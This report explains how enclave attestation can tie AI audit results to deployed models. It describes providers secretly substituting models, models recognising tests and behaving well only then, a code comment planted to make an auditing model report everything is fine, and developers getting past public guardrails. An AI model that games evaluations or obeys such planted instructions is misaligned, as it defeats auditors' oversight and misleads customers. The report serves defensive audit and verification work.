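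Signing every reply takes time, about a tenth of a second in one test on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. A busy service could sign many replies at once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how to do this for several parties' results. With four results, whose hashes are $L_1$ to $L_4$, the enclave signs only

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(L_1, L_2),\ H(L_3, L_4)\big).$$

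The third party receives $L_3$, $L_4$ and $H(L_1, L_2)$, so it can recompute the root and check the signature without learning what the others asked. The enclave hashes the weights only once, at start-up.

A commercial service already provides part of this link. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Microsoft's Azure runs language models in TDX virtual machines and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. A developer would still have to connect those versions to an audit result.

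The customer's software also has to check the attestation and refuse to continue if the check fails. D usually writes that software, and could leave out the check, serve most people from ordinary machines, and use the enclave only for customers who ask for proof. Attested inference is therefore most useful to companies and regulators that run their own verifier.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

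D can change how a model behaves without touching its weights.

| What D changes after the audit | Possible effect | How to keep the audit result relevant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to be more helpful lowers the refusal rate | Put the prompt's hash in both the audit's and the service's attestation |
| Filters | D passes the test with a filter and sells the model without it | Measure the filter and report scores with and without it |
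| Tools | A model that doesn't know a software flaw can look it up | Test with the tools that customers get |
| Quantisation | The compressed model refuses different requests | Test and hash the compressed file |

Differences like these are common. *API-TAIL* (2026) classified 36 commercial endpoints for two open models. Ten of the endpoints served 4-bit weights, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the customer's temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are.

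The evidence on quantisation is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites work in which heavy compression made models more vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards, while moderate compression sometimes made them more resistant. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) cites research that found severe losses of safety when models wrote free-form answers. These findings are another reason for A to test the version D sells.

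A developer may change its system prompt every few weeks, and after each change the score is no longer linked to the model people use. D and A could rerun the test each time, since the enclave lets A reuse its questions.

### Detecting a substituted model from outside

If D doesn't serve its model from an enclave, outsiders have to infer from the replies which model they are getting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models. They identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to special prompts with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

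These were resellers, so the results are weak evidence of how developers treat their own customers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a fingerprint supports a claim about a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that an endpoint that passes once may later use a different model.

A harder case is a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* looks for this by giving each reply to the claimed model and calculating how surprising the model finds it:

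$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprise the model predicts at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. A reply the model wrote itself should have a $z$ near zero, while another model's reply may score much higher. Honest providers also shift $z$ by using different settings, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still have a $z$ above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would produce.

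With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the provider replaced some of the advertised Qwen3.8-27B's replies with replies from its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, the method never detected a 10% share and detected a 25% share only 7% of the time. This is the most worrying case, because a developer that replaces an audited model will probably use a close relative.

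The method also needs the claimed model's weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, concludes that customers of a closed model can only compare its replies with earlier ones from the same API. This may show them that something has changed since the audit, but not whether D ever served the audited model. D and A could in principle solve this by running the test in the audit enclave, which already holds the weights. A would collect replies from D's public service and encrypt them for the enclave, which would score them and release only the count. The enclave would also need D's system prompt, and the test would be less reliable if the service hides the model's reasoning.

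A dishonest provider can try to recognise the tests, so A should send prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists recognising tests and mixing replies from both models among the possible attacks.

D can also commit to its model without enclaves. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash commitment to its model. For each reply, it also records the numbers from which the model chose its tokens, about one kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a commitment to them. Auditors check randomly selected replies with cryptographic proofs. The random checks make cheating risky for D, but only the selected replies get a full check.

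### Whether the test measures the right thing

The signature on a score can be valid even if the test was bad. For example, if all 500 of A's questions ask for hacking help directly, the model may refuse 95% of them and still help anyone who presents the task as homework.

A good test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that current models can often distinguish tests from real use. It is less clear how much this changes their behaviour.

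The hardware can't detect a model that behaves well only during tests, because its weights, and so its hash, are the same in tests and in normal use. The model can recognize a test mostly from the questions, which might describe an invented company with a suspiciously simple network, and the enclave passes these to the model unchanged. The enclave may also add clues, since a model with no internet access and simulated tools has more reason to suspect a test. A can write more realistic questions or use steering to weaken the model's recognition of tests. Both methods can run in an enclave, but A's researchers still have to judge whether they worked.

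### What the other machines are doing

An attestation covers one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the operator's hypervisor can start a second one on the same hardware and run a different model there. The two are isolated, so the first can't report what the second is doing.

This hardly matters if a company only wants to know how one model behaves, but it could defeat a treaty that limits training. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, and the operator hides 1% of this capacity:

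$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.01 = 10^{17}\ \text{operations per second}$$

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^7\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

The figure of $10^{24}$ operations is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. GPUs rarely reach full speed, and at 40% of it the hidden training would take about 290 days. During that time, the attestations could make it look as if every GPU was busy with approved work.

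Researchers have proposed several checks from outside the enclave:

- Inspectors could meter the data centre's electricity and network traffic, because training and ordinary use have different patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation, and that nobody had systematically tested whether operators could disguise their workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has since used measurements from an H200 GPU that include training hidden within declared serving.
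- Inspectors could ask a GPU for a quick calculation that requires the declared weights. At the fastest loading speed that Asad and Grunseid measured, a GPU that had swapped out 70 gigabytes of weights would need more than a second to reload them, so its answer would be late.
- Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen jobs in a confidential virtual machine to see whether the operator overstated the computing they needed. If 1% of the declarations are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the operator exaggerates every job by 1%, the inspectors have to measure each job that precisely.
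- Cankaya and colleagues would hash and timestamp all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic.

An operator that wanted to cheat would have to keep its false account consistent across all of these checks. But none of the checks would find a data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

### An auditor in a box

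D and A can also run repeated checks on D's conduct with the "auditor in a box", the open-weight language model that carries out agreed commands inside an enclave. The model could search each week's new training data for A's questions, including reworded versions, and output only "yes" or "no", which would release 52 bits a year. Without an enclave, A would need access to the training data or D would need to see the questions.

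Both sides can examine an open model before they rely on it, but D can also practise fooling an identical copy. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a similar design for auditing private code, considers a developer that hides instructions in a comment telling the auditing model to report that everything is fine. The design hashes all the files before the questions begin, so the developer can't add new instructions after seeing the questions. Hashing first helps less in a weekly check, because D knows the question in advance.

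The model also has access only to the data that D supplies, and D could train on a different set. A's staff would have to visit occasionally to confirm that the enclave receives the data D actually uses.

For some questions, ordinary software is enough. Imamura runs automated security tools on a developer's private source code in an enclave and signs the findings together with the code's hash. An attestable build then links that code to the running program. The prototype ran Bandit, which checks Python code for common security mistakes. D could use this to give A some evidence that unpublished inference code is secure, but it wouldn't show whether the code is designed to deceive.

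### Attested guardrails

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever breaks its rules. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* proposes using an enclave to prove to customers that a guardrail ran. The enclave's measured image contains a public guardrail and a wrapper program. The developer then loads its private agent, and the wrapper passes everything the agent receives or produces through the guardrail. Each reply comes with an attestation that covers the wrapper, the guardrail, the customer's input and the reply. Unlike an audit result, this proof remains valid when the developer changes the agent.

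In tests on Nitro, the enclave made replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. The attestations exposed every simulated attempt to alter the guardrail or the reply.

The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. The paper warns that a dishonest developer can study a public guardrail, find a way past it, and still present valid proofs. A financial news agent could mislead its users this way. A private agent that can run its own commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail, so the paper suggests limiting the developer's part to prompts that can't execute anything.

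### Legal standing

Regulators are starting to require audits and access to models, but not attested results. Illinois goes furthest among the US states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the laws in California and New York have no equivalent.

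The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including its own published framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model. The developer has to provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it may insist on an on-site review and forbid copying. These rules protect D's secrets much as a supervised room does, but they don't give A's questions comparable protection.

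The EU gives the evaluator more protection. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model's API, weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and to make the provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. The Commission would still need to confirm that the provider had switched it off, and an enclave could help it do so.

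Neither the Illinois audit provisions nor the EU access rules mention attestation or enclaves, so an attested result has no special status under them, though an auditor could presumably use one as evidence. The Illinois Act also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might apply to a developer that publishes one good attested score and hides 26 bad ones.

The Illinois Act requires each framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If D's framework committed it to attested tests, the annual auditor would have to check whether D had carried them out.
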